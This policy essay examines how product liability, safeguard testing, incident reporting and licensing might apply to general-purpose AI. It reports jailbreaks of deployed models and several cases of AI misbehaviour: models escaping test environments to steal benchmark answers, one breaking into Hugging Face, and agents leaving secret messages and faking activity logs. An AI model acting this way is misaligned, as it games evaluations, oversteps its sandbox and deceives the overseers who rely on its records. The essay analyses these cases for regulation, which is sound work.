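The European Union has answered by statute some questions that American judges are deciding case by case. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, is due to apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software, including AI systems used over the internet, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable without proof of carelessness. It covers medically recognised psychological injury as well as physical injury.

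The directive also helps injured people prove their case. They must still show a defect, damage and a causal link, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes the defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the injured person shows that it is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. Its liability also isn't reduced if someone else's act contributed to the damage, which could matter when a user harms a third party.

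The directive has a gap that resembles the problem in *Garcia*. Its preamble says that information is not a product, and gives the content of e-books as an example. A developer could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is information too. In California, the parents of a woman with epilepsy are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A European court hearing a similar case would have to decide whether the defect was in the system or only in what it told her.

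The directive also leaves companies a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit this defence. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people sue over careless use of AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### American bills

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers over defective design or inadequate warnings. The act would settle whether AI is a product or a service, a question Conway could resolve only for Garcia's claims. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their AI, provided the developers publish information about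 how their models work and where they fail.

Since January 2026, a company sued in California over harm from an AI system it developed, modified or used cannot defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The state's companion chatbot law, which took effect the same day, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000. They still have to show that the violation injured them, but they can rely on a duty written in the law instead of having to persuade a jury that a safer design existed.

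## Can a safeguard for general-purpose AI be specified and tested?

A legal duty to fit a safeguard is easier to enforce when someone can test whether the safeguard works. For table saws, the CPSC had one probe and one limit, a maximum cut of 3.5 millimetres. Developers and outside laboratories now test the safeguards on general-purpose AI, and their results distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones. But passing a test means much less for a model than for a saw, because people deliberately look for ways around AI safeguards and developers keep changing the product.

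### What makes a blade test work

The blade test is simple because the hazard is narrow. The depth of a cut rises in proportion to the speed of the hand, so an engineer can measure it at one speed and estimate it at others, and a few runs are enough. The brake tested in the laboratory is also the same one used in the shop.

A general-purpose model can give dangerous help with hacking, chemistry or biology, and people can ask for it in countless ways. No physical law connects the model's answer to one request with its answer to the next, so testers have to rely on large samples. If a safeguard fails in a share p of attempts, the chance of seeing no failure in n attempts is

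(1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that a safeguard's failure rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p attempts without a failure. For a rate of one in a thousand, that is about 3,000 attempts. The result holds only for requests like those in the sample.

Safety engineers usually narrow the problem by specifying where a product will be used. For a self-driving car, they list the road layouts, speed limits and weather it must handle. McDermid, Jia and Habli call this "downstream" safety in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025). Most safety work on large AI models is "upstream", meaning that researchers examine whether a model could explain how to make a bomb or evade human control, regardless of where it will be used.

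### The main safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, called such safeguards "nascent" in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). Developers now use several at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, for example, describes layers that include training, blocking and monitoring.

| Safeguard | How it works | What a pass would mean |
|---|---|---|
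| Training to refuse | The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests | The model declined the harmful requests in the sample |
| Filters | Smaller AI systems check requests and answers and block dangerous ones | The filters caught nearly all the harmful samples and few harmless ones |
| Removing training data | The developer leaves dangerous material out of what the model learns from | The model cannot do the dangerous task, whoever asks |
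| Routing | A filter sends risky requests to a weaker model | The filter caught the requests, and the weaker model could not do the task |

Safety engineers prefer to remove the hazard itself, and removing training data comes closest to that. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the Chinese lab Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download, run and alter). Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts, which allows a fairly clean comparison. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%.

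K3.1 Pro would meet a standard that required developers to remove hacking material, but would fail one that capped hacking skill at the previous model's level, since it solves more than twice as many tasks as that model. Removing the material reduced its measured skill by only about a tenth, presumably because a model that is good at programming can work out much of what was removed.

Anthropic used routing in Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 handed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that could not complete the riskiest ones. It also handed over requests that looked like attempts to copy its abilities into another model. Routing makes a false alarm less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer. But a tester has to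 check both the filter and the weaker model, and repeat the check when the developer replaces either one. By August, Anthropic was sending biology requests to the newer Opus 5.

### How often safeguards fail

In 2024, developers mostly chose their own safety tests. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate the leading models. To make comparison easier, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues tested 24 models on the same five benchmarks.

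Outside testers now publish more of these comparisons. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists, for each of 54 models, the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons gets past the safeguards. In reports from November 2026, the safeguards on Google's Gemini 4 Neon failed in 5.7% of chemical attempts and 6.2% of biological ones, and those on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra failed in 1.4% of chemical attempts.

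Even with these low rates, an attacker who tries repeatedly may succeed. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone would have even odds of at least one success after about 12 chemical attempts on Neon and about 50 on Astra. The real odds could be lower, because a developer can close the account of anyone who keeps trying, or higher, because people learn from their failures. Some successful attempts also yield only information that a chemist could look up.

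*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, instead measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. It broke the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. UL similarly rates burglar-resistant safes by how many minutes they resist a tester with tools. Cost is probably the better measure for a standard, since even an imperfect safeguard can make an attack too expensive for most people.

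A test also has to count false alarms, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on refusing harmful requests, just as a saw that never started would pass the blade test. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The index combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether models still refuse harmful requests under common adversarial techniques.

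A model may also already have the answers to a test, a problem saw engineers never had. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data, but that may not be enough if a model can search for answers during the test. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 for escaping a test's closed environment and finding the benchmark's answers online.

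### Attackers and accidents

Saw accidents resemble one another, so a brake that has worked in thousands of accidents will probably work in the next one. Attacks on an AI safeguard are less predictable, because one person can find a rare weakness and tell everyone else, and a failure that testers almost never saw can become common within days. A saw's user also wants the brake to work, whereas an attacker wants the safeguard to fail and means to harm other people.

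The first weeks of Fable 5 show how hard it is to judge such a failure. Before the launch, participants in an outside bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a whole class of dangerous help, without finding one. Britain's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers then got past the safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government responded on June 12 by restricting foreigners' access to the model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone.

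Anthropic says the failure was minor because less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same code. It also says it had set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so someone could get slightly past a filter without reaching anything dangerous. The company has an obvious interest in calling the failure minor, but the comparison with weaker models is a reasonable test of how much an attacker gained. Anthropic also says that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were very strong.

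Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the company restored access on July 1. The figure covers only that technique, and the new filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to such attacks. If so, a standard that allowed no failures would keep every capable model off the market.

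### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2024, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that testing a model alone can't settle whether it is safe. They give the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or file. The email can be ordinary because the danger is in the linked page, which the model never sees. A developer could therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Similarly, most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary biology, and a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries and add the misleading context later.

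They conclude that most defences against misuse should be outside the model, for example in the software that scans incoming email. They make exceptions for material that is harmful however people use it, such as sexual images of children. They also want outsiders to lead the testing, because a developer that finds a misuse it can't prevent would be better off not knowing. Ketan Ramakrishnan has a similar worry about developers who fear lawsuits.

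*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) agrees with much of this but objects to the blanket claim. Some measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it, and choosing between them takes skill.

Fable 5 supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main point. Anthropic also offers the underlying model to a small group of trusted organisations as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* notes that without its safeguards, Fable 5 is as good at hacking as Mythos. So a certificate for the model alone would cover two products with very different risks.

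They were also right that blocking by subject blocks harmless requests. At launch, Fable 5's filters blocked almost all biology questions, including everyday ones about health. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained filter sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model, while still generally catching the dangerous ones in tests. Filters can evidently separate harmless from risky biology better than the phishing example suggests, although professional work in virology and toxicology still goes to the weaker model.

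One of their premises is now outdated. They could say in 2024 that the information a bioterrorist would want from a chatbot was already on the internet, but Anthropic has since found in its assessments that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere. That is a good reason to restrict the model even when nobody can tell what a particular user intends.

### Updates after the test

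Fable 5 changed several times in its first two months.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch |
| By June 10 | Anthropic reverses a hidden limit on using the model for AI research |
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends access for all users |
| July 1 | Access returns with a new cybersecurity filter |
| August 7 | Anthropic announces a retrained biology filter |

A certificate issued at launch would no longer have described the product accurately by July. The limit on AI research was covert, according to Fortune (2026), so even at launch testers could have mistaken it for a lack of ability.

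Product rules generally assume that a product stays the same after it goes on sale. CSES's *Study on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Product Safety* (2021), which a British regulator commissioned, drew on interviews with 48 people and found that those rules were poorly suited to software updates and AI that keeps learning after sale. It was unclear how far the law covered dangers caused by later changes or by a maker's failure to update the software.

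Updates also have a large advantage because they can quickly change products already in use. Anthropic's new cybersecurity filter reached every user less than three weeks after the suspension, whereas a bench saw without flesh detection stays in use for ten years on average. A standard could keep that advantage by requiring developers to repeat the tests after each significant change. Automated tests make this practical, but testing by skilled people who try to break a safeguard takes longer, and a long wait for approval would delay urgent fixes.

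### Open-weight models

A developer can't update copies of an open-weight model that others have already downloaded or, as Constantin notes, recall them. Filters, routing and monitoring normally run on the developer's computers, so someone who runs the model on their own computer can run it without them. Safeguards added in training stay in the model, but the new owner can train it further. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of efforts to restrict open models, but they accept that monitoring is a notable potential advantage of closed ones.

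British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, around the time of its release. According to The Decoder, the model's safeguards did not block work on offensive hacking, but it was much less skilled at hacking than the leading American models. At that point, its limited skill reduced the risk more than its safeguards did. K3.1 Pro, released three months later, was far more skilled.

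A useful certificate for an open-weight model would have to cover what the model can do after someone has removed or altered its safeguards. The tests would also have to come before release, because the developer can't withdraw the model afterward. Owners remove the guards from saws too, but that problem is milder because each owner alters one saw and mostly endangers himself. A person who removes a model's safeguards can share the altered version worldwide.

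### Narrow products are easier to test

Fixed tests suit AI products that do only one job. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes a system that its engineer has limited to two answers, "HotDog" and "Not HotDog". The system can't explain how to build a weapon, however capable the model inside it is.

A product that gives only two possible answers can still cause harm. If a camera fails to detect a hand near a saw blade, the user can lose a finger. But an engineer can test that camera with a probe that looks like a hand and still apply the 3.5-millimetre limit. The task needs a narrow range of conditions as well as few possible answers. Automatic emergency braking does one job, but NHTSA found that 2025 models had trouble in poor light.

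CSES concluded in 2021 that existing safety and liability rules were adequate for many AI consumer products already on sale. Its *Update on OPSS Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research* (2024) found limited evidence of concrete harm from such products. But its conclusion applies better to washing machines than to chatbots, and CSES finished the research in September 2024, a month before Megan Garcia sued Character.AI.

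A company can also build a narrow product from a general-purpose model by allowing it only a few outputs or actions. This would make many business uses easier to certify, but the product would lose the flexibility people want from a general assistant.

### AI standards in 2026

Developers still have no agreed standard for how well a safeguard must work. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published its own safety framework. The forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that members find it hard to set thresholds and decide which safeguards are sufficient.

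AI companies have made more progress on ranking failures. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft ranks a bypass by how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily others can find it. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system that Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares to the one security engineers use to score software flaws. Neither scale sets a limit on failures, but setting one may require a scale first, as the CPSC's limit for saws depended on UL's research on cuts.

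FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use. Other developers would then find it hard to call the defences impractical, as mower makers did once two companies were selling mowers that met the three-second limit. But a list of required defences dictates a design, and attackers may make it obsolete. A performance standard could instead set a budget for testers, the most serious failure they could find within that budget and still pass the safeguard, and the highest acceptable rate of false alarms.

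A standard for products on sale would still not cover some risks. Korzekwa (2023) complains in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that many proposals ignore the technical and strategic realities of building powerful AI safely. OpenAI confines models to closed environments during research and monitors them when its own staff use them, which suggests that a model can be dangerous before any customer has it.

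*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American proposal from November 2026, would put independent examiners inside AI companies. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, similar to the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels. By comparison, the CPSC took more than five years to go from its first notice on table saws to a proposed rule, even though it was dealing with a single hazard, the blade.

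## Can AI safeguards wait until harm has been counted?

The CPSC spent years on table saws partly because it had to count the injuries and then work out which saws had caused them. Its data stayed relevant during that time because the saws on sale in 2021 cut people in much the same way as those on sale in 2010. This approach is harder to apply to AI because nobody has a reliable count of the people it has hurt, developers release stronger models every few months, and a few of the possible harms are so large that even one case would be too many. People who want to act sooner therefore rely on other evidence, mostly tests of what a model can do and reports of near misses.

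### What gets recorded

An injury rate is a fraction:

rate = injuries the product caused / amount of use

For saws, the CPSC estimated injuries from its hospital sample, NEISS, and use from sales. Neither method works well for AI.

A hospital can record that a table saw caused an injury because the patient knows what cut them, but someone who took the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice may never mention the chatbot. Public collections of AI incidents rely on journalists instead. The best known, the AI Incident Database, consists largely of news stories that people submit and editors group into incidents, and the OECD runs a monitor that gathers news reports automatically. These collections are good for spotting unexpected kinds of harm, but they can't show how common each kind is. They miss harms that no reporter covers, and a rise in entries may only mean that reporters have become more interested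 in the subject.

Some governments now require AI developers to report safety incidents. Under California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, developers of the most advanced models have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. New York and Illinois have also enacted reporting laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). All three states define such an incident identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Three of the four categories require actual harm, and the highest threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. By comparison, a maker of ordinary consumer products must tell the CPSC about a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, even if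 nobody has been hurt.

An incident in July 2026 showed how much the state laws leave out. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model could hack, with their usual filters turned off, in an environment without internet access. The models found an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local reported that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack. A California official told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned of it only because OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed it.

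OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still listed better incident reporting among California's needs. Developers also send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summaries describe what could happen, so they don't add to a count of injuries. The chair of the assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

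The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as deaths, to the European AI Office. In July, Arnold and Llerena expected enforcement to begin soon. The act also lets Europe share confidential information with other countries that sign an agreement, so American officials might first learn about some incidents from Brussels.

Developers hold the best records, but they find only the incidents they look for. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described a search of about 141,000 records of tests in which the company thought Claude might have reached the internet. The search found three break-ins to other organisations' systems but missed some records, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched 481 million records of tests and training, had Claude review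 the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

The first search gives a rate of one incident in 47,000 records, and the second gives one in 120 million. The rates differ by a factor of about 2,500, although they are based on nearly the same incidents. All four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, which had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Neither rate is much help in estimating the risk to an ordinary user.

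No one has put together the information needed to calculate an injury rate per user. OpenAI has said how many people use ChatGPT each week, but many of them also use other chatbots, and nobody can count the people running an open-weight model at home. The injured person may also not be a user, as in the suits over shootings and killings. A regulator could make some progress by requiring developers to share usage data and by interviewing a sample of injured people, as the CPSC does, but that would take time.

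### How many models fit inside one rule

The number of new models that arrive while a safeguard is on its way is

models = delay / time between models

Six months between major models is a cautious assumption, since Moonshot released Kimi K3 and the much stronger K3.1 Pro three months apart.

| Safeguard | Period | Months | Models at one every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible steering column | Federal proposal to requirement | 13 | 2 |
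| Refrigerator door that opens from inside | Act of Congress to requirement | 26 | 4 |
| Mower blade stop | Industry petition to requirement | 106 | 18 |
| Airbag | First working system to requirement | 348 | 58 |

The number of models matters because each new one makes the existing injury data more out of date. A mower sold in 1982 had the same sort of blade as one sold in 1977, so the CPSC could use its 1977 injury count to predict how many injuries a brake would prevent. But a count of the cyberattacks people carried out with Kimi K3 would have been a poor basis for predicting attacks with K3.1 Pro.

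The comparison makes AI look somewhat worse than it is, because updates to hosted models reach users at once and a performance standard can outlast the products it was written for. But AI rules can go out of date quickly. California's governor signed SB 53 less than ten months before an incident it did not cover.

### Can society learn from a catastrophe?

Max Tegmark's objection to learning from mistakes also applies to counting harm. A society can count accidents only after they happen, and the count is more useful when there have been many. The society must also still be able to respond. An attack with an engineered virus could kill millions of people before anyone had a second case to compare it with.

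Years without a disaster are also weak evidence about the risk of a rare one. If the chance of a disaster is 1% a year, ten years will pass without one 90% of the time. If the chance is 0.1% a year, ten years will pass without one 99% of the time. Ten years without a disaster therefore barely help to tell the two risks apart. For AI, those years would also mostly involve models much weaker than the next one.

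Measuring the danger directly is not yet a good substitute for counting harm. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Developers publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

The usual reply is that most harm from AI so far has been ordinary, and that people have learned from it. Chatbot companies added safeguards within weeks or months of the first lawsuits over suicides. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, yet California's attorney general opened an investigation, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, and OpenAI asked for a stronger law. Aviation also learns this way, and pilots have reported near misses to a NASA-run system since 1976. Schneier and Ottenheimer consider aviation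 perhaps the best model for AI, because investigators examine every airline crash closely. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, goes further and calls the fear of harm from AI "a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

The reply is right about most harms, including the ones now in court. It works less well for catastrophes, because a small incident warns of a large one only if they have a common cause. A badly isolated test environment could be such a cause, so the Hugging Face attack was a useful warning. But a terrorist who gets help with a virus may not have failed at something smaller first. An AI system that hides what it is doing would also leave fewer near misses to study. Outside investigators found that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, so that worry is no longer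 speculative.

Ziosi calls the choice of when to act an "evidence dilemma", because a premature rule can entrench policies that don't work, while a late one leaves people exposed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic says his company supported only disclosure laws at first because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law could have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real problem. By June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the hacking ability of Anthropic's own models had settled the question and that it was time for binding rules.

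### Acting before anyone is hurt

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking, without waiting for criminals to use it. It later delayed the first stage of training for an upcoming model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its behaviour. The company says no incident prompted the delay. Amodei, its chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

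OpenAI also held back, pausing some internal work on its Astra model after finding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, Fortune (2026) reported. This is a weaker example of acting before harm, because the pause came less than a month after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

Makers can reverse voluntary safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that Anthropic has given up a lot by taking precautions, though he thinks circumstances forced several of them. He also relays a critic's list of steps away from caution, including a new safety policy that dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. Anthropic's restraint also does not protect a competitor's customers unless the competitor copies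 it.

California's legislators also tried to act early. In 2024 they passed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to have annual outside audits and to keep a way of shutting their models down. Eight of the state's members of Congress called the bill's concerns "hypothetical", and the governor vetoed it. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 and is running for Congress on the issue, now says that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Covering the attack would not necessarily have prevented it, but annual audits might well have included the test environment that failed.

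### Was the risk low enough to wait?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, has examined whether Anthropic's models were dangerous enough to need such safeguards. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models working against people's interests was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication, but it removed nothing.

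This finding is a poor reason to wait long for new rules, though opponents can fairly cite it as a reason not to panic about the models of July 2026. If a saw is safe only because its motor is weak, the maker needs to add a guard before fitting a stronger motor, and AI developers are increasing their models' abilities every few months. METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from AI that speeds up AI research. But METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

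### Who gains from a slower pace?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on developers to slow down so that safety work could keep up. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and independent evaluators inside the companies. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and the government could block risky training or releases. Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

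Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Some supporters of regulation have a similar worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants rules but doesn't want to leave them to Anthropic and OpenAI.

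The charge has some support. If every developer has to wait the same time, the leader stays ahead. A draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in the autumn would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz doubted it was better than no bill. Nathan Calvin, the critic whose list Mowshowitz quotes, thought the bill would also have made it very hard for the government to block a model. But in his November essay, Amodei says states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and his June proposal would apply only to models trained with a large amount of computing power, which would spare most small firms. A rule can also benefit the company that asks for it and still prevent injuries, as the flesh-detection rule probably would have done.

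Sacks would rely on product liability instead, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). That may be enough for ordinary harms, but for a catastrophe it means waiting for the harm and then suing a company that can't pay for it.

### Licensing, as for medicines and aircraft

A regulator that approves products before sale doesn't need an injury count. In June, Amodei compared advanced AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for four risks: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, loss of control, and automation of research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a release.

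Cars don't really belong on Amodei's list, because American carmakers certify their own models and NHTSA checks some of them after they go on sale. Medicines do need approval, but by his figure the process typically takes seven or eight years. A developer that releases a model every six months would release about 15 more while waiting for permission to sell the first.

American law already has a much lighter version for children's products. One of more than 400 laboratories accepted by the CPSC must test each product before it goes on sale and again after any material change, and the maker issues a certificate based on the results. As one option, Amodei suggests a similar system of private testers that the government authorises and inspects. This would suit a product that changes as often as a chatbot, but only if the testers had a standard to test against, and AI developers have not yet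 agreed on one.

How much licensing would slow AI development depends largely on what has to wait. Suppose a review takes three months and delays only the release. Customers get every model three months late, but models can still arrive every six months because the developer trains the next one during the review. If the developer also can't use the new model for its own research during those months, each cycle could stretch to nine months, and the developer would release four models in three years instead of six. That is an upper estimate of the slowdown, since researchers could keep working with the older model. Amodei's proposed wait is meant to slow the pace, but it would also delay any medical or scientific advances that depend on better models.

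Officials could also misuse power over releases, for example by holding up a company for political reasons. Amodei would therefore limit that power to the dangers on his list and add protections against favouritism.

Licensing only at the point of sale would also have missed the Hugging Face attack, because one of the two models was not on sale and the other was running without its normal filters. Medicine and aviation regulate trials as well as sales. A company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration before it gives an experimental drug to people, and a prototype aircraft needs its own certificate to fly. The equivalent for AI would be rules on how developers isolate and monitor a model during training and testing. Arnold and Llerena recommend regular reports on unreleased models, which would also give companies less reason to rush a risk assessment before a launch.

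An American licence would not bind a developer abroad that publishes its model for anyone to download. Regulators can keep an unapproved aircraft out of their airspace, but they have no comparable way to keep out a downloadable model. Wiener cites the number of such models already in circulation as a reason for not supporting a complete pause.
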